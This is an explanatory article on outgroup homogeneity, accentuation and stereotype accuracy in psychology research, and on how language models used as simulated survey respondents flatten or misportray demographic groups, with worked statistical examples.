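# Outgroup homogeneity and exaggerated group differences in human judgements and simulated respondents

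## Ingroups, outgroups and simulated respondents

Outgroup homogeneity is the tendency to judge members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. Psychologists have studied it for decades, along with a related tendency to exaggerate the differences between two groups. More recently, researchers have found similar errors when they instruct large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions as a member of a particular group.

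A person's ingroup is a group they belong to, and an outgroup is one they do not belong to. The same group can therefore be an ingroup for one person and an outgroup for another, as women are for a female and a male reader. When different people judge the same group, it is easier to call its members insiders and the non-members who judge it outsiders.

A Black woman could answer the question "What is it like to be a Black woman in American society today?" from her own life. A White man could try to imagine what she would write, and a language model could answer if instructed to speak as a Black woman. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked this question in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, and collected all three kinds of answer for 16 groups.

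The Black woman's paragraph is a first-order answer because it reports what she herself thinks. A second-order answer is a prediction of what members of a group think, such as a White man's guess at how Black women would rate the difficulty of their own lives. If he instead writes the paragraph in her voice, he produces an outsider imitation, which is worded like a first-order answer but based only on his second-order beliefs.

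A model's paragraph is harder to classify as an insider's or an outsider's because the model's training text includes both what Black women have written and what other people have written about them, mostly with no label to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues therefore test for misportrayal, which occurs when a model's answer for a group is closer to outsiders' imitations of that group than to insiders' own answers.

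### Who uses simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model answering a question in place of a person, usually after a researcher has told it which group that person belongs to. An instruction to speak as a member of a named group is called an identity prompt. Wang and colleagues used "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America" and equivalent prompts for other groups. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man".

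Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two common methods. In one, the researcher gives the model a few traits such as age, gender and education, presents the question or experiment, and asks how this type of person would respond. The other uses a particular person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts to build a "digital twin". Both methods are cheap and fast. Some researchers also hope to use them to study small minorities and other people who seldom answer surveys. This would rely heavily on the models' knowledge of groups, since human answers to check against are scarcest for small minorities.

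Polling organisations are experimenting with the method. Gallup works with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel gave in-depth interviews, which the partners used to build simulated respondents. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, say that Gallup will not use them for its published population estimates, but they see possible uses in trying out draft questions, modelling hard-to-reach populations and testing how different groups might react to something new before a full survey. Pew Research Center tested digital twins of its own panel members, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that they did a poor job of estimating the public mood. Pew's policy is that only real people answer its surveys, as Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center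 is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes how Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built a synthetic poll at the survey firm Verasight. They drew the records of 1,000 adult citizens from US Census microdata, which include age, sex, race, education, income and place. Census records contain no political information, so the team used statistical models based on about 15,000 real interviews to assign each record a likely party, ideology and 2024 vote. They gave every profile to GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions. Then they weighted the output as they would an ordinary poll.

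For market research, Toluna and Qualtrics already sell synthetic panels that draw on survey respondents' data (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). In YouGov's Parallax service, real panel members check what their digital twins produce, and the company warns that simulated answers cannot carry a margin of error. Wang and colleagues also list product testing among the reasons for identity prompts, because a designer may want reactions from many kinds of users.

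In March 2026 the organisation Heartland Forward released a "poll" on maternal health in which the respondents were software agents from a company called Aaru. According to Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), 78.8% of respondents supported more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths. Support for that, for longer Medicaid coverage after a birth and for paid maternity leave stayed above two-thirds in all 15 geographies. This result suggests that the geographies differ little on these policies, but it is not based on interviews with people who live there. The news outlet Axios presented the figures as the views of American adults and later had to add a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, as Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*. 50+1, a site that collects polls, cited the release in explaining why it excludes synthetic ones.

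Governments are also turning to models to predict how "rural voters" might react to a climate law or how a neighbourhood might respond to new zoning, according to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025). A city that did this would want to know how residents' opinions differ as well as the average opinion.

### Spread, gap and difficulty

Suppose people rate how hard their lives are, from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard). A person or model that has to supply these ratings for a group can misjudge the spread of the answers, the gap between that group and another, or the overall level of difficulty.

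Too little spread within a group makes its members look more alike than they are. The classic human form is outgroup homogeneity, which means seeing an outgroup as less varied than one's own group. Someone who judges the outgroup correctly can therefore still show the effect by overestimating the variety in their own group. A model has no group of its own, so researchers compare its output with real people's answers. Wang and colleagues use "flattening" to mean that a model's repeated answers for one group vary less than the answers of the group's real members. Wang, Shan and Ku use the same word for almost the opposite problem, in which differences between groups shrink toward zero.

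The way a researcher collects the answers can account for some of the missing spread. Suppose a model gives every member of a group a 70% chance of answering "yes". If the researcher records only the most likely answer for each member, the group looks unanimous. Averaging the probabilities would instead give 70% "yes". Wang, Shan and Ku raise a related worry about Pew's twins, that drawing a single answer per respondent can turn a common attitude into a near-unanimous one.

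Exaggeration of difference means stating a larger gap between two groups' averages than members' own answers show. Because it concerns only averages, a judge can exaggerate the difference while still picturing plenty of variety within each group. Difficulty inflation means describing life in a group as harder than its members describe it, whether or not the group is compared with another.

These errors can occur separately. A judge who has read that one group averages 3.0 and another 3.4, but who pictures every member as typical, estimates the gap correctly but underestimates the spread. Someone with many acquaintances in both groups may estimate the spread correctly and still place one average half a point too high. A third person, who believes that everybody's life is harder than people admit, might raise both averages equally, which overstates difficulty but leaves the gap unchanged. If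 he instead raises the lower average from 3.0 to 3.9 and the higher one from 3.4 to 4.0, he overstates the hardship of both groups but understates the difference between them.

Anthis and colleagues make a similar distinction for models. A simulation can include more members of an underrepresented group, which adds variety across groups, and still portray all of them as one stereotype. Results so far conflict on whether simulated respondents exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The models that Wang, Shan and Ku tested mostly made groups look more alike than they are.

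### The variance share

One common summary of group differences mixes spread and gap in a single number. The variance share is the proportion of all variation in answers that group membership explains. Take two groups of equal size whose averages differ by a gap *g*, and let the answers inside each group have the same standard deviation *s*, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from its group's average. The overall average lies halfway between the groups, so each group's average sits *g*/2 away from it. The variance between groups is then (*g*/2)², the variance within them is *s*², and

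$$\text{variance share} = \frac{(g/2)^2}{(g/2)^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose insiders' own ratings average 3.0 in one group and 3.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each. The between-group variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the within-group variance is 1.2² = 1.44. The difference between groups then accounts for 0.04/1.48, or 2.7%, of the total variance, so knowing someone's group barely helps predict that person's answer. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

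The table sets these invented insiders beside judges who get different things wrong.

| What the judge gets wrong | Group averages | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 and 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7% |
| Too little spread | 3.0 and 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Too large a gap | 2.8 and 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Too much difficulty, equally in both groups | 3.7 and 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7% |
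| Too little spread and too large a gap | 2.8 and 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% |

Cutting the standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.3, with the gap unchanged, raises the between-group share of variance elevenfold. A random member of the higher group now outscores a random member of the lower group about 83% of the time, so the comparison is no longer close to a coin toss. Doubling the gap while keeping the standard deviation at 1.2, which is closer to what most people would understand by "exaggerates group differences", raises the share less than fourfold. A high share in a model's answers therefore does not prove that the model overstated the gap between groups, since it may only have made each group too uniform.

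The share can also hide errors. It doesn't change if a judge overstates difficulty equally for both groups. A judge who shrinks the gap to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.3 also gets a share of 2.7%, the same as the insiders', even though both figures are badly wrong. A researcher who wants to know what went wrong has to report the gap and the standard deviation separately.

Near the ends of the scale, an error in a group's average can also cause an error in its spread. No rating can exceed 5, so ratings in a group with a very high average cannot vary much. At an average of 4.8, the standard deviation cannot be larger than about 0.87. A model that inflates difficulty that far will therefore show too little spread, even if nothing else about it favours uniform answers.

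### Exaggerated compared with what?

A judgement is exaggerated only relative to some benchmark. For questions about experience or opinion, the obvious benchmark is insiders' own answers, and the definitions of exaggeration of difference and difficulty inflation both rely on it. This benchmark is imperfect because insiders who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't, and because people adjust their answers toward what others will approve of. Anthis and colleagues note this second problem in the human data that simulations have to match.

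Comparing a model's answers with outsiders' answers shows whether the model does worse than a person in the same position would. Suppose insiders average 3.4 and outsiders imitating them average 3.8. A model that averages 4.3 overshoots both. Because it is closer to the outsiders (0.5 away) than to the insiders (0.9 away), it also counts as misportrayal, at least on a measure based only on averages. A model that averages 2.9 is 0.5 below the insiders but does not count as misportrayal, because it is closer to them than to the outsiders. Misportrayal therefore depends on which group the answers resemble, not on the size of the error. The comparison is also fair only if the model and the outsiders did the same task, since writing one imagined reply in the first person is different from estimating a group's average.

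External facts such as income or health records offer another check, which works best for circumstances. A researcher can in principle compare a simulated respondent's savings with financial records, but attitudes can mostly be checked only against what people report. The same is true of how hard people find their lives. If two groups differ more in income than in the hardship their members report, a judge who infers hardship from income will overestimate the difference in hardship ratings, even if the judge is right about income.

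An assumption that looks like a stereotype can also be accurate. Anthis and colleagues point out that a model which assumes equal numbers of men and women among chief executives, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid bias, would simulate them badly, since about 90% of those at Fortune 500 companies in 2024 were men. A model that made most American pharmacists men would make the opposite mistake, since 60% are now women. The correct answer to a question can also depend on the benchmark. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English respondents has to repeat that view, even though it is false.

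## Seeing an outgroup as all alike

Psychologists began to measure outgroup homogeneity around 1980. In one of the first experiments, George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) tested how much students at Princeton and Rutgers, two rival universities, would conclude about a whole university from one of its members. According to the website Changing Minds, the students watched a video of someone making a choice, such as which music to listen to, and then judged whether others at that person's university would choose the same. Some were told that the person attended their own university, and others were told the rival one. They expected more of the person's fellow students to make the same choice when the person came from the rival university.

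It is reasonable to generalise in this way if you believe a group is uniform. Suppose a student thinks rock fans make up either 90% or 10% of the rival university, with both equally likely. Her best guess is 50%. After she sees one student choose rock, the 90% possibility becomes nine times as likely as the other, and her best guess rises to 82%. Another student thinks the share is either 60% or 40%. He also starts at 50%, but after watching the same video, his best guess rises only to 52%.

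The result has another possible explanation. A student who already knows roughly how many people on her own campus prefer rock learns little from one more example, so she would generalise less from it even if she had no opinion about how varied the campus is.

Dixon's *Key Study* (2017) describes the third of four experiments by Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart (1982), in which 90 women from three sororities (social clubs for women students) at the University of Oregon judged their own sorority and the other two. The researchers picked sororities that were close to one another and had similar values. The women rated each sorority on ten topics, including studiousness, dress, partying and the strictness of the house rules, and also rated how similar its members were to one another. In all three sororities, the women rated their own members as less alike than women from the other two did.

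Park and Rothbart compared what insiders and outsiders thought of the same sorority women, so real differences between sororities could not explain why outsiders saw the women as more alike. If the study had only shown that women rated another sorority as more uniform than their own, those women might have been right. Park and Rothbart did not measure how much the members really varied, so the outsiders may have seen too little variety, or the insiders too much.

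The women also disagreed about averages. On the eight topics they considered favourable, each sorority rated itself above the other two, which cannot be true of all three. They considered partying and sexual activity unfavourable, and two of the three sororities thought these were more typical of the other sororities than of their own.

Park and Rothbart also asked men and women what percentage of each sex fit various stereotypes, and what percentage had characteristics that went against them. Both men and women described the other sex in more stereotyped terms than their own, according to *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996), a review of the first decades of this research.

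### Measuring how much variety people see

Researchers have used many techniques to measure how varied a group looks to someone. These four are common:

| Measure | What the participant does | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Marks the two points on a scale between which half of the group's members fall | Spread |
| Distribution | Places 100 imagined members along a scale, for example from "very introvert" to "very extrovert" | Spread, and also the average |
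| Estimated percentages | Estimates how many members fit a stereotype and how many fit its opposite | How strongly the stereotype applies |
| Overall similarity | Rates the group between "almost all are alike" and "all are completely different" | General impression |

Unlike the other measures, estimated percentages depend heavily on the group's average. Suppose interest in sport follows a bell curve, and anyone above a certain point counts as a sports fan. If a judge places a group's average half a standard deviation above that point, 69% of the group are fans. If the judge places it a full standard deviation above, 84% are. A researcher who uses percentages would conclude that the judge sees the group as more uniform in the second case, but only the average has changed. The range measure would be the same in both cases because the spread is the same.

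Park and Judd (1990) gave people several of these tasks and compared the results. Devos and colleagues report that the answers had two main components, the spread of the members and the strength of the stereotype, which appeared to be uncorrelated. Someone who thought a stereotype fitted most of a group did not necessarily picture a narrow range of people. The overall similarity rating was only loosely related to either component. Even so, many researchers used a single measure, which Devos and colleagues deplore.

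Their survey of the field lists more than 40 studies. Outgroup homogeneity appears more often than the reverse, but they left out research in which people saw both groups as equally varied, so we can't tell from the list how common the effect is.

The meta-analysis *Measuring the Measures* (Boldry, Gaertner and Quinn, 2007) pooled 177 effect sizes from 173 independent samples, with 12,078 participants in total. On average, people saw slightly more variety in their own group than in the outgroup, and the tendency was reliable. It was weaker in "minimal" groups, which experimenters create on a trivial or random basis, than in groups that exist outside the laboratory.

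The 11 measures in the meta-analysis gave systematically different results. The differences also depended on the groups' relative status, so in some situations one measure showed outgroup homogeneity while another showed that people saw their own group as more uniform. Boldry and colleagues suggest that each measure requires a different mental task. For example, estimating how many engineers like parties may bring a stereotype to mind, while marking the range may make you think of the most and least sociable engineers you know. An effect that appears on only one measure may therefore have nothing to do with how varied people think a group is.

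### Contact and the sampling of information

The most popular explanation is that people know more members of their own group. In the model of Linville, Fischer and Salovey (1989), people judge a group by recalling individual members and seeing how much they differ. The same process applies to ingroups and outgroups, but most people can recall more members of the ingroup.

Sampling alone can then make the outgroup seem less varied. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the range from lowest to highest averages 2.3 standard deviations among five randomly chosen people and 3.7 among 20. Someone who remembers 20 insiders and five outsiders will therefore, on average, find the insiders' range about 60% wider, even if the two groups vary equally. The difference is smaller if the person judges variation by the average squared distance from the remembered sample's mean, which on average gives 95%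 of the true variance for 20 people and 80% for five. The predicted bias therefore depends on how people turn their memories into a judgement, as well as on how many people they know.

If contact is the cause, the effect should disappear between groups whose members know one another equally well. Linville's team found the effect when young and old people judged each other, and when students judged those of other ethnic origins. Male and female students, who mix all the time, saw almost as much variety in the other sex as in their own. This fits the contact explanation, but Park and Rothbart had found the effect between men and women. Their percentages measured how far people applied stereotypes, so both results may be right. Meeting women every day could teach a man how much women vary without changing his view of what a typical woman is like.

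Islam and Hewstone (1993) studied Hindus and Muslims in Bangladesh and found that people who had more contact with the other religious group saw its members as more varied. It is unclear which caused which, since people who already see the other group as varied may be more willing to meet its members.

Contact with one's own group can also make it seem more uniform. Worchel, Coutant-Sassic and Grossman (1992) put people in groups of four. Members who had not yet interacted saw the other group as more uniform than their own. Members who had already interacted saw their own group as more uniform, although they now knew it better. Members also saw their own group as more uniform after one competition, but after two competitions they saw the other group as more uniform, which is the usual pattern.

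A group can also look more uniform than it is because people who choose when to stop sampling tend to stop once the picture seems clear. If half of a group's members are friendly, the first two that a newcomer meets will be alike half of the time, and a newcomer who stops there will have seen a uniform sample. In experiments where participants decided when to stop, short samples looked more uniform than longer ones and led to more extreme judgements. This problem would arise more often when people judge outgroups, because they usually gather less information about them.

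Much of what people know about outgroups comes second-hand, through stories and the media, often as a stereotype. More of this information doesn't necessarily make a group look more varied. Kashima and Kashima (1993) gave people facts about four members of a fictional group. People saw them as more alike after learning what the four had in common, and as more varied after learning how they differed. A person who reads ten articles repeating one stereotype about a group may see less variety in it than someone who has read nothing.

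### Thinking about oneself and making comparisons

Judd and Park (1988) found that people could see one group as more varied than another even when they had the same information about both. Contact alone does not easily explain this. The usual explanation draws on what Brauer (2001) calls Park and Rothbart's "dual storage model", which proposes that people judge an outgroup mainly from their general impression of it, but judge an ingroup from both a general impression and what they know about particular members, including themselves.

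Codol (1984) tested the model's claim about the self by asking people to think of their own professional group first as including them and then as excluding them. The outgroup looked more uniform by comparison when they included themselves. Park and Judd later had people think aloud while making their judgements. People mentioned themselves more often when judging the ingroup, as the model predicts, but mentioned other individuals more often when judging the outgroup, which it does not predict.

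When the participants described their own group, they mostly talked about its subgroups. Park, Ryan and Judd (1992) followed this up by asking business and engineering students to list the kinds of people they could think of in each subject. The students listed more kinds for their own subject, and those with the biggest difference between their two lists also showed the strongest outgroup homogeneity. In a second experiment, the researchers asked some participants to think about a group's subgroups before judging it, and these participants saw the group as more varied. Because the researchers decided who did this exercise, the second experiment showed that thinking about subgroups affects the judgement, whereas the first showed only a correlation.

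Self-categorisation theory attributes the effect to the comparison a person is making. People who are thinking about "us and them" look for what separates the groups and overlook differences within each. When they think only about their own group, they compare its members with one another, or with themselves, and notice how they differ. They seldom have a reason to compare the members of an outgroup with one another, so most of their judgements about it come from comparing it with their own group.

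Unlike the contact explanation, the theory predicts that people will see their own group as more uniform when they compare it with an outgroup than when they judge it alone, even though they know just as much about it in both cases. Haslam and colleagues (1995) found this pattern. This effect may also explain some of the inconsistency between studies, because some questionnaires present both groups side by side and others ask about only one.

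People may also have motives for seeing a group as uniform. Wilder (1986) suggested that a uniform outgroup is easier to discriminate against and that a varied ingroup is better protected. Devos and colleagues found no experiment that tested this explanation. There is better evidence that seeing a group as uniform affects how people treat it. In later experiments, people favoured their own group more strongly when researchers made the outgroup, but not the ingroup, appear uniform.

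### When people see their own group as uniform

Minorities are the best-known exception to outgroup homogeneity. Simon and Brown (1987) divided people into two groups, supposedly by how they had done on a perceptual task, and told them how large each group was, varying the two sizes independently. People in a minority saw their own group as more uniform, while everyone else saw the outgroup as more uniform.

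The size of the outgroup did not affect how uniform it looked, and control participants, who belonged to neither group, did not consistently see the smaller group as more uniform. This suggests that small groups do not simply look more uniform to everybody. People in minorities also identified more strongly with their groups. Simon and Brown concluded that being in a minority threatens self-esteem and that people respond by seeing their own group as more uniform. A group whose members are alike can seem stronger and more united.

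Whether people see an outgroup as more alike than their own group also depends on what they are judging. Kelly (1989) asked English students who supported the Labour Party about Labour and Conservative supporters. They thought Labour supporters were more alike than Conservative supporters in their political views but less alike in personality. Members of a party have good reason to want agreement on politics but much less reason to want similar personalities.

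In an early study that also went against the usual pattern, Stephan (1977) had American schoolchildren (297 Anglo, 241 Chicano and 212 Black) judge all three groups. The pupils tended to see their own group as more uniform than the others.

Some psychologists have proposed that status explains many of these exceptions. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) summarises studies in which members of socially dominant groups saw outgroups as more uniform, while members of subordinate groups saw their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. Both groups would then see the subordinate group as more uniform.

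Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) had high-power and low-power groups interact and judge each other. They then asked observers to rate the same groups, telling only some of them which group had power. The results suggested that members of the powerful groups actually differed more from one another. If the same happens outside the laboratory, people who see more variety in a dominant group may be partly right rather than simply biased.

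The best direct evidence on race in the United States is almost the reverse of what a status pattern predicts. In four studies of young White and African Americans, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) found that the African Americans showed outgroup homogeneity, as in earlier research, but the White students did not. Under a status pattern, White students would see African Americans as uniform, and African Americans would show little or no outgroup homogeneity.

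It helps to separate the two patterns with a little algebra. Let *A* be the higher-status group and *B* the lower-status one, and let *V*<sub>AB</sub> be the variety that members of *A* see in *B*. The first letter is the judge's group and the second is the group they judge. Then

$$\text{outgroup homogeneity} = \frac{(V_{AA} - V_{AB}) + (V_{BB} - V_{BA})}{2}$$

$$\text{status effect} = \frac{(V_{AA} - V_{AB}) + (V_{BA} - V_{BB})}{2}$$

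The first is positive when people on average see more variety in their own group. The second is positive when people on average see more variety in *A*, whichever group they belong to. The ratings in the table are invented, and higher numbers mean more variety.

| Pattern | *A* judges *A* | *A* judges *B* | *B* judges *A* | *B* judges *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgroup homogeneity only | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
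| Status effect only | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Both, equally strong | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Outgroup homogeneity, with the status effect reversed | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

In the third row, the two effects cancel out for members of *B*, who see no difference. If the status effect were any stronger, they would see their own group as more uniform. The last row follows the same general pattern as the results of Judd and colleagues. A researcher who questioned only members of *A* could not distinguish the first row from the second, because *A*'s members give the same ratings in both.

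### ChatGPT's texts about eight groups

Lee and colleagues looked for the status pattern in a language model by having ChatGPT write about African, Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. They used separate prompts for men and women, which made eight groups. Each prompt asked for 30 words in one of 13 formats, such as a biography, a social media profile or a funny story. They collected 500 texts for every combination of group and format, or 52,000 in all. The model refused only 50 times, and the team replaced those answers.

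To compare the texts, they used an older language model called BERT to turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and grammar. Texts with similar meaning and wording tend to get similar lists. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity of two embeddings **u** and **v**:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

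Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and –1 when they point in opposite directions. The most similar pair of stories about African American men began "In a world divided by prejudice, he shattered stereotypes" and "In a world divided by prejudice, he defied stereotypes". By this measure, a group is portrayed more uniformly when the texts about it are more similar on average.

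Five hundred texts make 124,750 pairs, so the 104 prompts gave almost 13 million similarity scores. Lee and colleagues rescaled these to have a standard deviation of 1. Compared with texts about White Americans, the average similarity was higher by

- 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans
- 0.31 for Asian Americans
- 0.18 for Hispanic Americans.

If the scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 59% of the time. This difference is modest, but all three gaps also appeared with six other ways of producing the embeddings.

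The gap between women and men was only 0.037, which corresponds to 51%. It came largely from Hispanic Americans, among whom texts about women were about 0.12 standard deviations more similar than texts about men. For White Americans, the main measure showed no gender difference. On two of the six alternative measures, texts about White and Asian American men were more alike than texts about women in the same groups. As in the research on people, a small effect could change direction depending on the measure.

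The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so the 13 million scores are far from independent, and the reported standard errors of less than 0.001 are too small. The analysis also assumed that the differences between groups were the same size in all 13 formats. The agreement between seven sets of embeddings is better evidence for the finding about race than the p-values are, although all seven sets came from the same texts.

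Part of the similarity came from the subject matter, because ChatGPT wrote about hardship and adversity more often when the person belonged to a racial minority. But texts about minorities were also more alike when Lee and colleagues compared only those about hardship, and when they compared only the rest, so the shared topic does not explain the whole gap. Similar phrasing could account for part of what remains.

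The prompts may also have affected the result. Writers often leave out "White" when they describe a White American, so the phrase "White American man" probably has a narrower set of associations than White men in general do. Lee and colleagues think this made their estimate of the racial gap too low. They tested only explicit labels, and a name such as "Jane Lopez" might have led to different texts.

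The researchers compared ChatGPT's texts only with one another, not with texts by or about real people. They could therefore show that the model portrayed minorities as more uniform than White Americans, but not that it portrayed any of these groups as more uniform than they are. Guinote and colleagues' finding is relevant here because more powerful groups may really be more varied.

The result also comes from an old model, the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations older than the GPT-5.4 that Morris, Leff and Enns used for their synthetic poll. How similar a model's texts are depends on its training and on its randomness settings, which Lee and colleagues left at their defaults. The figure of 0.33 applies to very short texts from that version and is not a reliable estimate for current models.

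### A judge without an ingroup

ChatGPT does not belong to any of the eight groups, so it cannot see its own race as more varied than others. For each comparison, Lee and colleagues had only the variety that the model *M* gave to the dominant group and to the subordinate one. In the notation above, they could calculate *V*<sub>MA</sub> – *V*<sub>MB</sub>, which has the same form as a status effect. Outgroup homogeneity in the strict sense needs judges from both groups, because it depends on how their judgements differ.

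Rubin and Badea (2012), in *They're All the Same!. . . but for Several Different Reasons*, list four influences on how much variety people see in a group:

- which group the judge belongs to
- how much the group really varies
- the group's social position
- its average on the trait in question.

Only the first requires the judge to belong to a group. A model can pick up traces of the other three from its training text.

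ChatGPT could also pick up outgroup homogeneity from the people who wrote its training text. Lee and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why its texts about dominant groups are more varied. Dominant groups may appear more often in the training data, which would give the model more varied examples of them. Or the data may mostly reflect the dominant group's view of the world, including its stereotypes about everyone else. In the second case, ChatGPT would be copying White writers' judgements of other groups. If those writers rate White Americans 6 for variety and another group 4, the model's texts will show the same gap whether or not members of the other group agree. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether the gap comes from one group's view or from a tendency in both groups to see the higher-status group as more varied.

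A researcher could get all four quantities by using identity prompts that ask the model to judge both groups, first as a White man and then as a Black man. If each simulated judge saw more variety in his own group, the model would be imitating outgroup homogeneity. The researcher could then compare the model's judgements with those of human judges. A model that showed the textbook effect when simulating young White Americans might not match how they actually judge the two groups.

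## Exaggerated differences between political groups

Sorting things into two categories can make the categories look further apart, even to someone with no stake in either. Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes (1963) showed this by asking people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. Some participants saw the four shorter lines labelled A and the four longer ones labelled B. These participants overestimated the difference between the longest A and the shortest B much more than participants who saw no labels, or labels unrelated to length. Tajfel and Wilkes also expected lines with the same label to look more alike, but found much weaker evidence for this.

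Psychologists call the effect accentuation, and it also affects judgements of familiar things. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement (1994) asked people to estimate average temperatures for particular days of the year. They estimated a bigger drop between 25 August and 2 September than between 2 and 10 September, although both pairs are eight days apart. In an experiment by J. Richard Eiser (1971), participants rated how permissive statements about drug use were. Those who knew which statements came from pro-drug newspapers and which from anti-drug ones rated the two sets further apart than those who did not.

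Myron Rothbart and Tiffany Lewis (2006) found that members of a university marching band exaggerated the differences in temperament between three groups within the band that were in fact much alike. Members exaggerated most where they expected the biggest differences, and how much they preferred their own group had no effect. Those who had been in the band longer saw larger differences, so more contact did not correct the exaggeration.

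### Rare but distinctive traits

Accentuation does not explain why people exaggerate some differences and overlook others. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose that people picture a group through the traits that best set it apart from some other group. They call such traits representative, following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. For a trait *t*, a group *G* and a comparison group –*G*, representativeness is the ratio

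$$R = \frac{\Pr(t \mid G)}{\Pr(t \mid -G)}$$

When people think of a group, the traits that come to mind first are those with a high ratio of how common they are in the group to how common they are outside it. People then give these traits too much weight when they estimate what the group is like.

For example, about 10% of Irish people have red hair. Suppose the share elsewhere is 2%. The ratio of the Irish share to the share elsewhere is then 5 for red hair and 90/98, or 0.92, for all other colours. Bordalo and colleagues consider several rules for how strongly this ratio distorts people's estimates. A simple one multiplies each true share by its ratio and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Red hair gets 10 × 5 = 50 and everything else gets 90 × 0.92 = 83. Under this rule, someone who starts with the correct figures would estimate the share of redheads at 50/133, or 38%, almost four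 times the true share.

The distortion is smaller when the ratio is closer to 1. About 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, compared with about 13% of all Americans. The same rule inflates Florida's 17% to 22%. The largest age group in Florida is people between 19 and 44, but they are no more common there than in the rest of the country, so they don't come to mind when people think of Florida.

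Because the ratio depends on the comparison group, a stereotype should change when that group changes. If 10% of the comparison group also had red hair, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would be correct. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with sets of everyday objects. They kept the target set the same and changed only the comparison set. When the new comparison set made some types of object distinctive, participants' estimates for the target set shifted toward those types.

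For answers on a scale, this mechanism can widen the gap between groups without making either group look uniform. Suppose the ratings of the two invented groups, which average 3.0 and 3.4, follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The multiplication rule moves each average away from the other by the full size of the real gap, to 2.6 and 3.8, which triples the gap but leaves the standard deviations unchanged. If the two groups differ in variety instead, people should overstate that difference, so the more varied group would look even more varied than it is.

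### How accurate stereotypes are

Because the ratio is based on real frequencies, it predicts that stereotypes will usually get the direction of a difference right, which psychologists call a "kernel of truth". Much of the evidence suggests that stereotypes are more accurate than that. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Lee Jussim and others of studies on race and gender. Many of those studies found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people understated or exaggerated the real differences. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. Bordalo and colleagues also quote the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion from this research that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

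*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) cites an older review by Clark McCauley that found only weak support for the idea that people generally exaggerate group differences. In one study, by McCauley and Christopher Stitt (1978), White students estimated the characteristics of Black students fairly accurately and sometimes understated the differences. People may understate racial differences to avoid looking prejudiced. They have much less reason to do so in politics, where many readily say they dislike the other side.

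Some of the disagreement also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Suppose a judge guesses differences of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 where the real ones are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The guesses correlate perfectly with the real differences, but each is twice as large. A researcher who reports the correlation would call this judge accurate, while one who reports the size of the differences would say the judge exaggerates.

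Tal Eyal and Nicholas Epley (2017) offer another explanation for the mixed results, which is that people exaggerate mainly on the traits that come to mind most easily. Their main example was the belief that women are more socially sensitive than men, which was partly right but overstated the difference. People exaggerated less on traits that came to mind less readily. Eyal and Epley attribute much of this to regression to the mean. People think first of the traits on which they believe the groups differ most, and differences they overestimate are more likely to be among these. Researchers who study only famous differences will therefore find more exaggeration than if they had picked traits at random.

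### Moral stereotypes of liberals and conservatives

Graham and colleagues studied the stereotypes that American liberals and conservatives have about each other's morals. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much someone cares about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. In earlier research, liberals had scored higher on harm and fairness and conservatives on the other three. The 2,212 participants (1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives) were visitors to a research website. Each filled in parts of the questionnaire, either as themselves or as a "typical liberal" or "typical conservative" would.

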